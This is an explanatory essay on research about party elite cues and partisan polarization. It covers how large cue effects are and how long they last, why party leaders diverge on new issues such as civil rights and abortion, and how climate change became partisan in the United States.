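Estimates of party cue effects vary partly because studies test different issues. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined a new experiment on 34 American policy issues with data from earlier research. He estimated that the effects vary between issues one-third to two-thirds as much as they vary between published studies. A study of a single issue may therefore find a large or small effect mainly because of the issue chosen.

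The effect of cues depends partly on what people already think about an issue. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine similar experiments on international issues, including the rise of China and the use of military force. Each experiment presented a view held by many experts and attributed it to nonpartisan, Republican or Democratic experts. When supporters of the two parties had similar opinions and many people did not yet share the experts' view, all three kinds of expert moved opinion, even those from the opposing party. When the parties' supporters were already divided, people resisted the nonpartisan experts, and the partisan messages widened the division.

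Guisinger and Saunders also warn against reading too much into a small effect. If most people already agree with a message, it can change few minds, however much they trust the messenger.

Party cues can move opinion even among people with a personal stake in an issue. Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed 1,628 Danish public employees during a 2018 dispute over their pay and working conditions. Most of them strongly supported their unions. Some were told that a Social Democratic mayor was leading the employers' side, and others that a Liberal mayor was. Both statements were true because the employers' leader had changed during the dispute. Among Social Democratic voters, support for the unions was 80 out of 100 for those given no cue, 72 for those told about the Social Democratic mayor and 84 for those told about the Liberal mayor.

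But few of these voters sided with the employers. The share expressing consistently strong support for the unions' demands was 32 percent after the Liberal cue and 9 percent after the Social Democratic one. Slothuus and Bisgaard conclude that the party moderated its supporters' demands without turning them against their own interests. The same average shift can therefore mean that many people became less insistent or that fewer people changed sides. People changing sides would do more to widen the partisan gap in an ordinary poll that asks whether people support or oppose a policy.

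Barber and Pope conclude that people who care about an issue resist cues that conflict with their party's usual ideology but respond more strongly to cues that fit it. In the survey after the 2018 elections, Republicans who cared "not at all" about an issue moved by 16 percent of the scale after a liberal cue from Trump, while those who cared "very much" moved by 11 percent. After a conservative cue, the two groups moved by 3 and 9 percent respectively. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, and only 3 percent of all ratings were "not at all", so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. If the pattern is real, making people care more about an issue won't necessarily protect it from becoming partisan, because most party leaders give cues that fit their party's ideology.

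There is stronger evidence that information about a policy weakens party cues. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments that varied how much people knew about a policy and how hard they thought about it. Policy information reduced the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking did not.

Their second result agrees with Cohen's third experiment, in which conservatives who learned the parties' positions remembered about as many details of the welfare plans as those who didn't, and reported reading the article just as closely. So they had not followed their party out of laziness. The second result also doesn't conflict with the energy experiment by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, because they encouraged people to be accurate, not simply to think harder.

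On a new issue, few people know much about the policies or where the parties stand, and many have no firm opinion. These conditions go with large cue effects, so 8 points is a better starting guess than 3. Guisinger and Saunders's results are more encouraging, because they suggest that people will listen to a wider range of messengers before the issue divides the parties.

### What a cue's effect leaves out

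The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that figures like these don't measure how much partisanship shapes opinion. He makes this argument in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock 2025), a review of *The Power of Partisanship*, which is a book about the consequences of growing hostility between the parties. The book's experiments show that a party's support makes a policy more popular with its own supporters and less popular with the other party's. Coppock argues that this is not evidence for the book's main claim about what rising hostility has done to political and everyday life.

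The experiments compare similar partisans who did and didn't receive a cue. To measure the effect of partisanship itself, researchers would have to compare people who differ only in how attached they are to a party or how much they dislike the other one. Someone's party may influence which news she watches and which friends she talks to, and so shape her view of a policy even if an additional cue has no effect on her. And cues could move people just as much in a country where the parties' supporters got on well. An 8-point cue effect therefore doesn't mean that party accounts for only 8 points of a partisan gap, or show that the gap would shrink if the two sides disliked each other less.

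### How long one cue lasts

Almost all of these experiments measure opinion within minutes of the cue. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, by Tappin and Hewitt, also measured it three days later. In January 2021, they showed Americans where Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues on which the two leaders disagreed, such as foreign aid and auditing the Federal Reserve. The cues initially moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8 percent of its length. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, about half of the effect remained in the second.

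To check whether people were simply repeating answers they remembered giving, Tappin and Hewitt asked some participants for their opinion only in the second survey. The effect was no weaker among these people, so memory of an earlier answer cannot explain it. However, the estimate that 48 percent of the effect remained is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 84 percent. The researchers had also chosen issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects.

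The only other test that Tappin and Hewitt knew of was an earlier experiment by Coppock, in which the initial effect was smaller and had disappeared after ten days. Both results could be correct if the influence of a single cue usually lasts for several days and then fades. Coppock and two colleagues found that about half the effect of reading a newspaper opinion article remained after a month. The effects of detailed arguments may therefore last longer than those of cues, although Tappin and Hewitt point out that detailed arguments probably reach fewer people.

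### From a single cue to a wide gap

If one cue moves people by a few points and fades within days, it isn't obvious how leaders could produce partisan gaps of 50 points. One possibility is that people hear new cues before the effect of the old ones has gone. Tappin and Hewitt suggest that social media and partisan news could regularly "top up" the influence of cues, with little effort from the audience.

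Suppose each cue moves Democrats 3 points in one direction and Republicans 3 points in the other, opening a 6-point gap, and half of the remaining effect disappears every three days. If people hear a cue every three days, the gap just after each new cue eventually settles at 12 points (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...). The table shows the gap for other frequencies.

| How often people hear a cue | Gap just after a cue | Gap just before the next cue | Gap two weeks after the last cue |
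|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Every three days | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Every day | 29 | 23 | 1.1 |

Daily cues could thus sustain a gap nearly five times as large as a single cue produces. But the result depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades. If only 10 percent of it remained after three days, the low end of Tappin and Hewitt's interval, daily cues would produce a gap of 11 points. At the high end, 84 percent, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 points, which is impossible, so each cue's effect would have to shrink as the gap grew.

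People may also learn something permanent from each cue. If a tenth of every 3-point movement lasted, 50 cues would leave a gap of 30 points even after the temporary part had faded. The two processes can produce gaps of the same size, but if party leaders lost interest in the issue, a gap that depends on reminders would almost close within two weeks, while one that people had learned would remain.

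Both calculations assume that the fiftieth cue works as well as the first. The low estimate of 3 points on issues where people already know the parties' positions does not show that this assumption is wrong, because it measures only the effect of one more cue. People who already know where their party stands may have changed their opinions long before the experiment began, and those who receive no cue from the researchers have usually heard the earlier ones too. The total effect of cues on a familiar issue could therefore be large even when an experiment finds a small one.

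There is little direct evidence that the effects of cues accumulate, because these experiments expose people to a cue only once. The Norwegian survey comes closer, because it followed the same people through sixteen months of growing news coverage. The gap grew by only about 7 points in that time, and it was already about 20 points before the debate began. In Denmark, supporters moved twice as far and kept their new opinions, which is hard to explain if party influence always fades within days. But the Danish parties also kept their new positions, so their supporters may have kept hearing reminders. To find out whether opinions last without reminders, researchers would need to keep questioning people after party leaders had stopped talking about an issue.

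## Why do party leaders take opposite sides on a new issue?

Party cues can divide voters only once party leaders disagree, and on a new issue leaders often have no position. According to *The Culture War and Partisan Polarization* (Gamm, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), no major American party, national or state, seems to have taken a position on abortion before 1968. By 2016, every state party that wrote a platform had taken a side, with Democrats supporting legal abortion and Republicans opposing it.

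Party leaders can also agree on a new issue, avoid it or disagree within each party, as Democrats did over busing. Political scientists have four main explanations for why leaders so often take opposite sides, and more than one can apply to the same dispute.

### Pressure from organized groups

Most voters think about any one policy only occasionally, while a union or a campaign group may work on it every day. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) argues that such groups, rather than politicians who want to win elections, are the key actors in parties. Groups that want different things agree on a common agenda and then screen candidates for loyalty to it.

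These groups have the most influence when a party chooses its nominees. A politician who refuses a powerful group's demands may never reach the general election. Bawn and colleagues think parties try to please ordinary voters only as much as they must to win, which is often not much, because voters know little about politics.

The paper describes an imaginary country without parties, an example that National Review retells. A few groups join together to elect politicians who will give them the policies they want. Their success leads them to quarrel and angers people hurt by the policies, and eventually the groups form two rival coalitions. A group with a new demand then has to join one coalition, which gives its opponents good reason to join the other. Fossil-fuel companies and environmental groups later did this over climate change.

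Civil rights became a Democratic cause partly in this way. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a union federation formed in 1935, needed the support of Black workers because employers could otherwise hire them to replace strikers. Many of its organizers also came from left-wing movements that saw racial division as an obstacle to workers' unity. According to Schickler's *Racial Realignment*, the CIO became the most important organization campaigning for liberal policies from outside the Democratic Party, and it treated racial and economic equality as one cause. Southern Democrats opposed the CIO on both issues.

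A preliminary analysis of state party platforms in *Platforms and Partners* (Feinstein and Schickler 2008) supports this account. In states where the CIO was stronger, Democratic platforms were more liberal on civil rights, but Republican platforms were no more liberal and perhaps less so. When Feinstein and Schickler controlled for the CIO's strength, the size of a state's Black population mattered little.

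Groups that give money may have less influence than one would expect from their donations. In *Polarized Contributions but Convergent Agendas*, Drautzburg, Livshits and Wright (2026) model elections in which donors hold extreme views but candidates care only about winning. If a candidate moves away from the center to please her donors, her opponent gains more in donations than she does, so both candidates stay near the center. They move apart only when the total a politician raises helps her advance to higher office.

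### Splitting the other party's coalition

Any party large enough to win elections includes people who disagree. In 1970 the California Democratic Party supported abortion rights in its platform for the first time. Gamm and colleagues cite a newspaper report that more than 500 members of one Catholic church then announced they had changed their registration from Democratic to Republican. Their pastor, a Democrat himself, said he was leading them.

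Abortion was a wedge issue, one that divides the other party's supporters more than one's own. A Republican leader who opposed abortion could hope to win over Catholic Democrats who had never liked Republican economic policies. Richard Nixon took limited antiabortion positions in his 1972 campaign. According to Gamm and colleagues, David Karol, one of Bawn's coauthors, emphasizes how presidential nominees shaped their parties' positions on abortion to gain votes. In this account, politicians choose which groups to court as well as responding to the groups that already support them.

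A wedge issue is less useful to a party whose own supporters dislike the position it would have to take. Civil rights threatened to divide northern and southern Democrats, and President Truman decided not to run again in 1952 partly because he feared a permanent split. Republicans might have exploited this by championing civil rights, but Schickler argues that they would first have had to win over their own economically conservative supporters, who were skeptical.

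Leaders may also gain just by drawing attention to a conflict. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) reports an online experiment with 12,960 Americans, some of whom were prompted to think about an economic or cultural conflict but given no news about it. Their disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35 percent. Some also switched between conservative and progressive views, as groups outside the highlighted conflict lost influence on their beliefs. A churchgoing factory worker might side with the left on wages and the right on religion, so a politician can win him over by drawing attention to the conflict on which they agree.

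Some politicians may want the conflict more than the policy. *Polarization Entrepreneurs* (Stefes, Gabehart and Olofsson, 2026) describes politicians who use a policy dispute to strengthen their ideological base, extend their influence into other policy areas or win elections. It contrasts them with policy entrepreneurs, who have a solution ready and wait for a chance to get it adopted. Its main example is Donald Trump's rise. If this account is right, a compromise that satisfies both parties' policy goals may still fail because a leader benefits from keeping the dispute going.

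Their paper proposes a research agenda and does not test the idea. Testing it would be hard because a sincere opponent and a polarization entrepreneur may cast the same votes. *Entrepreneurs of conflict* measured personal insults, which are easier to observe. It used a language model to search for them in 2.2 million public statements by members of the 2023–2025 Congress. It reports that members of both parties made personal attacks, but Republicans did so more often. However, a politician can insult opponents without taking a new position on any policy.

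### Opposing the president

If a president's proposal that both parties could accept passes and works well, the president's party benefits at the next election, while the opposition gets little credit and may lose votes. Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) tests whether this affects the Senate, using votes from 1981 to 2004. The parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other votes, even after she controlled for the content of the issues. Presidents may have championed issues that were unusually divisive in ways her categories missed, but the result is hard to explain by ideology alone.

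Disputes over the debt limit, which caps government borrowing, involve little ideology. The party out of power can oppose raising the limit, although failing to raise it could greatly damage the world economy. When that party takes office, it has to raise the limit itself. Lee told Fitch, in *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, that an opposition does not need a consistent program and can criticize the government from every direction.

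She thinks close competition for control of Congress has made this behavior more rewarding. When Democrats seemed to have a permanent majority, Republicans bargained for changes to bills because they did not expect to write the bills themselves soon. After Republicans unexpectedly won the Senate in 1980, Democrats began forcing votes on subjects such as cuts to Social Security to make the new majority look bad. A new issue that would have produced a compromise in 1965 might therefore divide the parties today, even if politicians' beliefs about it were the same as they would have been then.

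Leaders also choose what to argue about. *Beyond Ideology* (Lee 2009) argues that Congress has increasingly concentrated on issues that reliably separate the parties. But an essay from the Social Science Research Council reports that members of both parties fairly often unite on important foreign policy issues, sometimes against the president.

### When the remedy suits one party

People who agree that a problem exists may disagree about who should solve it. In the 1940s, civil rights supporters asked state governments to ban racial discrimination by employers. Before the 1930s, Republican leaders had supported civil rights somewhat more than Democratic leaders did. But these fair employment laws required government to supervise private hiring. Democrats pushed for the laws in many states throughout the decade, while Republicans were largely indifferent or opposed, according to a 1949 article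 that Feinstein and Schickler cite.

This example also supports the group explanation, because the CIO wanted civil rights laws too. Groups can also change which remedies seem to suit a party. Major parts of the early New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of economic reform, had accommodated racial discrimination. Economic liberals came to see civil rights as part of their program only after Black voters and the CIO joined the Democratic coalition.

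Voters' existing opinions also matter. O'Brian (2020), in *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization*, argues that the parties divided more easily on abortion and gun control in the 1980s and 1990s because their voters had already divided on civil rights in the 1960s. Views on these issues were correlated, so a leader who took the expected side was more likely to find supporters who already agreed. If O'Brian is right, each party's voters may already lean toward one side of a new issue before leaders take a position. This fits the evidence that people's views now line up with their party across whole domains of issues.

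### When a leader prefers a divided public

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a leader who can spend resources to shift public opinion, with large shifts requiring disproportionately more than small ones. There are two possible policies, and she can enact the one she wants only if at least half the public supports it. Which one she wants may change from year to year as circumstances change.

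Suppose a leader gains 9 units of benefit from having the policy she wants for a year. She loses 1 unit if she shifts opinion by 10 points, 4 if she shifts it by 20 and 9 if she shifts it by 30. This year 70 percent of the public already supports the policy she wants, so she could do nothing. But there is an even chance that she will want the other policy next year, and she would then have to bring support for this year's policy down to 50 percent.

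| Support the leader chooses this year | Cost this year | Expected cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 70% (no change) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 63% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The leader's best choice is to weaken a majority that agrees with her, because a narrow majority is easier to reverse. Kunievsky proves that a leader without rivals never moves opinion further from an even split, and he calls this a "polarization pull". She values the flexibility that division gives her, not division itself.

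Kunievsky then adds a second leader, who takes over the following year and always wants the opposite policy. If support stays at 70 percent, the successor can overturn the majority at a cost of 4 and gain 9, so the first leader will get nothing next year. If she raises support to 80 percent, overturning it would cost the successor 9, which leaves him no profit, so the policy survives. Kunievsky calls this position a "semi-lock". There is an even chance that the surviving policy is still the one she wants, which is worth 4.5 to her, and raising support costs her only 1. She therefore raises it to 80 percent, whereas without a rival she would lower it to 63 percent.

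Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper. A leader without a rival would then find it worthwhile to shift public opinion even when the public is nearly unanimous. If support began at 90 percent, the leader in the example would leave it there at the original cost of persuasion, but would lower it to about 77 percent if that cost halved. The effect is less predictable with two leaders. At half the original cost, the first leader would find it worthwhile to raise support to about 92 percent, the level needed to deter her successor. At a quarter of the original cost, even unanimous support would not deter him. When Kunievsky simulated the contest over a long period, leaders who could not deter each other pushed the public toward an even split.

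The model uses no data on real leaders or publics, and it leaves out the harm that division does to a society. Kunievsky's measure of polarization also doesn't capture partisan sorting. By that measure, the town of 200 people did not become more polarized when its parties moved apart, because total support stayed the same. And because he assumes that the two leaders always want opposite policies, he cannot explain why leaders come to disagree about a new issue.

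Bonomi (2026) comes closer to explaining that, with a model of two parties that start out identical and compete for votes. Each party gains more from its first share of power than from any further share, so it prefers dependable support to a risky attempt to win everyone. The parties therefore appeal to different blocs of voters and offer different policies. Each then benefits if voters on opposite sides of the middle grow further apart, even if only the other party's supporters become more extreme. The parties also benefit when the same groups of voters disagree on several issues, which gives them a reason to divide voters on a new issue along existing lines.

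### Did national leaders move first?

Schickler nearly reverses Carmines and Stimson's account of race, in which Congress divided before activists and voters.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1936 | Black voters, who had voted Republican for decades, decisively supported Roosevelt |
| Late 1930s | Northern Democrats in the House began to support civil rights more than northern Republicans did |
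| About 1940 | Among voters, economically liberal white northern Democrats were much more likely than economically conservative Republicans to support key civil rights measures |
| Mid-1940s | Northern Democratic state parties had more liberal platforms on civil rights than their Republican counterparts |
| 1964 | The two presidential candidates, Johnson and Goldwater, took opposite sides on the Civil Rights Act |

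National leaders had the most to lose from choosing a side. In the short term, Roosevelt and other Democratic leaders tried to keep the support of both the white South and Black voters in northern cities (LSE, 2023). But a House member from a northern city did not need southern votes, and a state party could adopt a platform without asking the president. Activists could therefore win over the party one House member or state party at a time, before its national leaders chose a side.

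Feinstein and Schickler checked this with party platforms published in 22 states outside the South between 1920 and 1968. By the mid-to-late 1940s, Democrats had generally become the more liberal party on civil rights, even in states with very few Black residents. But New Hampshire's Democrats did not embrace racial liberalism until 1960, and Missouri's Republicans were at least as liberal as its Democrats until 1956.

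In the South, factions that wanted an all-white party took over Republican state organizations. According to historical research discussed in the Niskanen Center's *The Roots of the Parties' Racial Switch*, these takeovers began before national leaders made civil rights policy, and they helped Republicans make early gains in the region.

Abortion followed a similar course. Gamm and colleagues examined 1,771 state party platforms and newspaper summaries of another 206. Twenty Democratic state parties had called for legal abortion before the national party wrote its 1976 platform, which still avoided a clear position. Seven Republican state parties had opposed abortion by then. Some state parties took the position now held by the other party, including the Massachusetts and Utah Democrats, who opposed abortion rights at times in the 1970s. Gamm and colleagues found no single election or court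 decision after which the state parties suddenly divided.

This is strong evidence that presidents and congressional leaders don't start the process, but weaker evidence that ordinary voters do, because the state officials, mayors and activists who help write platforms are also elites. On abortion, both national parties had taken clear positions by 1980, before ordinary Democrats and Republicans had diverged on the issue.

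Schickler's evidence on race does include voters, but for 1940 he compares the most liberal Democrats with the most conservative Republicans. The gap between all Democrats and all Republicans was probably smaller, especially with southerners included. The CIO had also been campaigning for five years by then, so some of the voters who seemed to move before party leaders may have been following union leaders.

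### Telling leaders from followers

The order of events can be misleading because leaders, like Kennedy over Vietnam, may act on what they expect voters to want later. Researchers can also look for differences besides timing.

| What to observe | If leaders lead | If leaders follow |
|---|---|---|
| Which voters divide first | Those who know where party leaders stand | Those with a personal or moral stake in the issue, whether or not they know the leaders' positions |
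| Which politicians move first | Those closest to the national leadership | Those whose local voters or groups have already moved |
| What happens when a leader unexpectedly changes sides | Supporters change their views | Supporters object or leave, and the leader may retreat |
| What happens to politicians who refuse to move | Voters and local groups continue to support them | They lose nominations to challengers |

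When the Danish parties reversed their positions on welfare, their supporters changed their views too, which fits the middle column. The CIO's effect on Democratic platforms fits the last column, because state parties moved furthest where an organized group was strongest. On the same issue, groups can move politicians, who then move voters who had paid little attention.

Changes of government can help researchers distinguish the four explanations for why leaders diverge. If the parties swap positions on the same proposal whenever the presidency changes hands, competition for office explains more than belief does. If they keep their positions, the cause is more likely to be group demands or the kind of remedy proposed. Researchers could separate those two by looking at cases where a policy's supporters replace a regulation with a remedy the other party usually likes, such as a tax cut. If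 that party's leaders accept the new version even though the same groups are asking for it, they probably objected to the original remedy. A leader who is using the issue as a wedge should talk about it most when the other party is divided and lose interest once that party's supporters agree with one another.

The most useful data would come from a panel survey that starts before politicians take positions and asks people which groups they belong to and what they know about the parties.

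## How did climate change become a partisan issue in the United States?

Pollsters have asked Americans about the environment since the 1970s, and researchers have counted politicians' statements about the climate in Congress and in the news. Researchers can use these records to date the partisan split and test some of the explanations for it, but no panel survey followed the same Americans from before politicians took sides on climate change.

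### From the ozone treaty to Kyoto

President Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising less regulation, and his administration cut funding for a new federal climate research program. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cuts and won some of the money back. Yet Reagan also backed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988. In 1992, with President George H. W. Bush's support, the Senate approved the United Nations' first climate treaty without even recording how each senator voted.

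Voters in the two parties held similar views too. In the 1990 General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, more than 70 percent of Democrats and of Republicans said the government spent too little on the environment. Democrats had been about 10 points more likely to say so in the late 1970s, but the gap closed while a president committed to small government was in office.

The 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions, but more costly proposals soon followed. In 1993, President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy in fuels, called the BTU tax after the British thermal unit. His administration exempted some industries to win votes, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions. Congress settled for a small gasoline tax. Republicans used the BTU tax against Democrats in the 1994 elections, along with gun control and other issues, and won the House for the first time in forty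 years.

In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which rejected any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. Negotiators completed such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, that December after Gore flew in to rescue the talks. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

The administration campaigned for the treaty that fall, and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after this debate. The overall shares who expected global warming and who wanted the government to act stayed about the same. But strong Democrats had moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it, much as in the town of 200 people.

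Republican leaders were still divided in the late 2000s. In 2008, their presidential nominee, John McCain, supported cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In 2009, the House narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill with eight Republican votes. The Senate never voted on it, and no comparable bill has attracted Republican votes since.

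### How far apart are the parties now?

The figures below come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) and Kennedy and Pula's Pew Research Center report, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026).

| Statement | Year | Democrats agreeing | Republicans agreeing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
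| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity (Pew) | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
| | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 points |
| The federal government does too little about climate change (Pew) | 2018 | 89% | 35% | 54 points |
| | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

Gallup's shares are higher than Pew's partly because Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes, while Pew also lets them say that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they aren't sure. In 2026, 42 percent of Republicans chose one of those last two answers.

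Most of the Republican decline seems to have happened before 2016, because Pew's figure for Republicans has barely changed since. The gap between the parties in Pew's surveys grew after 2016 because more Democrats accepted that humans are causing climate change. The public as a whole did not become more skeptical over the same period. Gallup found that 64 percent of Americans blamed human pollution in 2026, compared with a low of 50 percent in 2010. Some of the change within each party may also come from people switching parties, which these figures don't separate from people changing their minds.

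Republicans also differ among themselves. Kennedy and Pula report that 48 percent of Republicans under 30 think the government does too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and older. Far more Republicans support American participation in international climate efforts (54 percent) than accept that humans are the main cause of climate change.

### Did Democratic leaders drive Republicans away?

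In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They used a computer program to code news stories and measure how often the public encountered messages from each party's leaders and other possible influences. Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common in the news.

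According to the Breakthrough Institute essay *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, between 90 and 100 percent of Democratic leaders' messages in news coverage since the 1990s have supported climate science or climate policy. Republican leaders' messages were mixed, and they became rarer after 2001. Fewer than 20 percent of them questioned climate science during George W. Bush's presidency, but during Obama's second term, more than 40 percent rejected either the science or policies to reduce emissions.

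Suppose that of 100 news stories from Obama's second term, 50 feature Democratic leaders and 10 feature Republican leaders, which is close to the reported coverage. If 90 percent of the Democratic messages support climate action and 40 percent of the Republican messages oppose it, a reader sees 45 supportive messages from Democrats and 4 opposing messages from Republicans. For those 4 messages to add as much to a Republican reader's skepticism as the 45 Democratic ones, each would need about eleven times the effect of a Democratic message.

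Gore was the most prominent Democratic messenger. Many Republicans had voted against him in 2000, and he was the advocate of climate action they knew best. When his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavorable view of him. The following year, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and in more than half of Fox News stories about it.

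The order of events doesn't prove that Democratic messages caused the skepticism. Democratic leaders talked about climate change most when they were close to passing laws about it, so Republicans may have been reacting to the proposed laws. The surge in coverage from 2007 to 2009 also overlapped with a severe recession, when many people may have cared less about distant threats. And a count of newspaper and television stories misses what people heard on talk radio or from friends.

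Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with almost 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more skeptical of it. In their Breakthrough Institute essay, they also cite other researchers' evidence that messages from Republican leaders who accept climate science reduce denial among Republicans.

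The experiment is better evidence of cause, though people who take paid tasks online are not a representative sample. It doesn't show whether Republicans were reacting against Democrats or following a position they assumed their own leaders held. A consensus cue should shrink the backlash in either case, by adding a Republican endorsement that partly offsets the Democratic one or by correcting the assumption about Republican leaders.

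### What Republican leaders contributed

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were much more likely than other conservatives to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. It is therefore hard to explain climate skepticism as part of a general conservative distrust of science. People who reject evolution often do so for religious reasons, which they may hold whether or not they follow politics.

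In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan dispute, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when leaders still seem to agree on a message. Tesler also compared countries and found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both skepticism among conservatives and belief among liberals.

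A national survey experiment provided evidence that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would make no such difference. Guber says one reason voters rely on leaders on climate change is the large gap between what climate scientists understand and what most citizens can judge for themselves.

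Tesler's results are compatible with Merkley and Stecula's. When Republican leaders rarely endorse climate science, Republican voters hear about it mainly from Democrats and have little reason to think their own party agrees. Republican leaders could therefore have contributed to skepticism by staying silent, even during the years when few of them openly questioned the science.

The influence of Donald Trump, the Republican leader who has questioned climate change most loudly, is harder to see. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) treats his presidency as a test of whether Republicans take their views of global warming from their own party's leaders. In Pew's polls, 20 percent of Republicans accepted that global warming has a human cause in 2016, before he took office, and 21 percent did in 2026. Worry did decline. Gallup found that an average of 15 percent of Republicans worried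 a great deal about climate change between 2009 and 2016, compared with 11 percent since then and a record low of 6 percent in 2026. Trump may have kept Republican belief from recovering as it did among other Americans, but most Republicans who could be persuaded to doubt climate science probably already did by the time he took office.

Voters and activists may have influenced Republican leaders in turn. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's nomination by a wide margin in 2010. He had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which angered many of the same voters, so his position on climate change may not have decided the result. But other Republicans could reasonably have taken his defeat as a warning against supporting climate policy.

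### How members of Congress talked about the climate

In *'Time to Wake Up'*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) studied the 2,727 floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 that mentioned climate change, global warming or greenhouse gases at least twice. They used a statistical model to group words that often appeared together into 18 topics, such as extreme weather, energy production and cap-and-trade.

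For the topics tracked over time, the estimates for the two parties overlapped in 1996 and then moved apart. Democrats talked more and more about public health, extreme weather and clean energy jobs, while Republicans talked more about fossil fuels and the costs of regulation. The main exception was the physical effects of warming, such as melting ice and rising seas. Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett, Republicans from Maryland, which has a lot of eroding coastline, joined Democrats in giving speeches about these effects.

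The overlap in 1996 is limited evidence of agreement because the model measures which words members used. A Democrat attacking climate denial and a Republican denying climate change can fall under the same topic. The study also begins after the BTU tax fight and the 1994 elections, so it cannot show whether the parties' speeches had already started to diverge.

Its most surprising finding is that, with gasoline near $4 a gallon, many Democrats said little in defense of a cap-and-trade bill that the Senate debated in June 2008. Joe Lieberman, an independent, and John Warner, a Republican, sponsored the bill. The week of the debate produced more climate speeches than any other in the twenty years, but opponents dominated it. Republicans called the policy "cap-and-tax", although conservatives had once liked emissions trading because it used markets. A voter who followed the debate would have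 heard far more about the bill's cost than its benefits.

Many of the later Democratic speeches also came from one senator, Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who gave 139 of the speeches, or 5 percent of the total. After he began speaking every week in April 2012, he gave about a third of all Democratic climate speeches in the Senate. Guber and colleagues think that Democrats relied too much on scientific evidence, while Republicans increasingly told stories. One Texas congressman, for example, described a round of golf in the 1960s during which the temperature fell from 90 degrees to 20. Guber and colleagues suggest that such stories are more persuasive and harder to rebut, but they did not test this on voters.

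### Did industry-funded doubt cause the split?

The best-known explanation is that companies with money to lose were responsible. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how industry groups, conservative think tanks and a few scientists spread doubt about climate science, helped by journalists who felt obliged to quote both sides. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before closing in 2001.

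Merkley and Stecula doubt that this campaign reached many voters directly. According to their Breakthrough Institute essay, people and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 percent of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but they denied the science in only 16 percent of their messages, mostly around the time of the Kyoto debate. The share of stories that emphasized scientific uncertainty fell from nearly 45 percent in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014. The partisan gap grew as doubt became less common in the news, which is evidence that news coverage of doubt didn't drive it.

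These figures weaken the explanation less for the 1990s. Doubt was most common in the news in 1997, the same year strong Democrats and strong Republicans began to separate. An early campaign could have given Republicans a reason for skepticism that they kept after the campaign faded. The upper limit, 25 percent of stories, is also a lot of exposure for a position that almost no climate scientists hold.

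Industry money could also have made climate change partisan by influencing politicians, a possibility that Merkley and Stecula accept. A Republican senator who depended on donations from oil companies had good reason to avoid endorsing climate science, even if his voters had never heard of the Global Climate Coalition. Whitehouse gives this explanation for Congress's failure to act. Money would then help explain why Republican leaders were silent or hostile, and party cues would explain how voters came to share that attitude. Counting news stories can't test whether money influenced the leaders.

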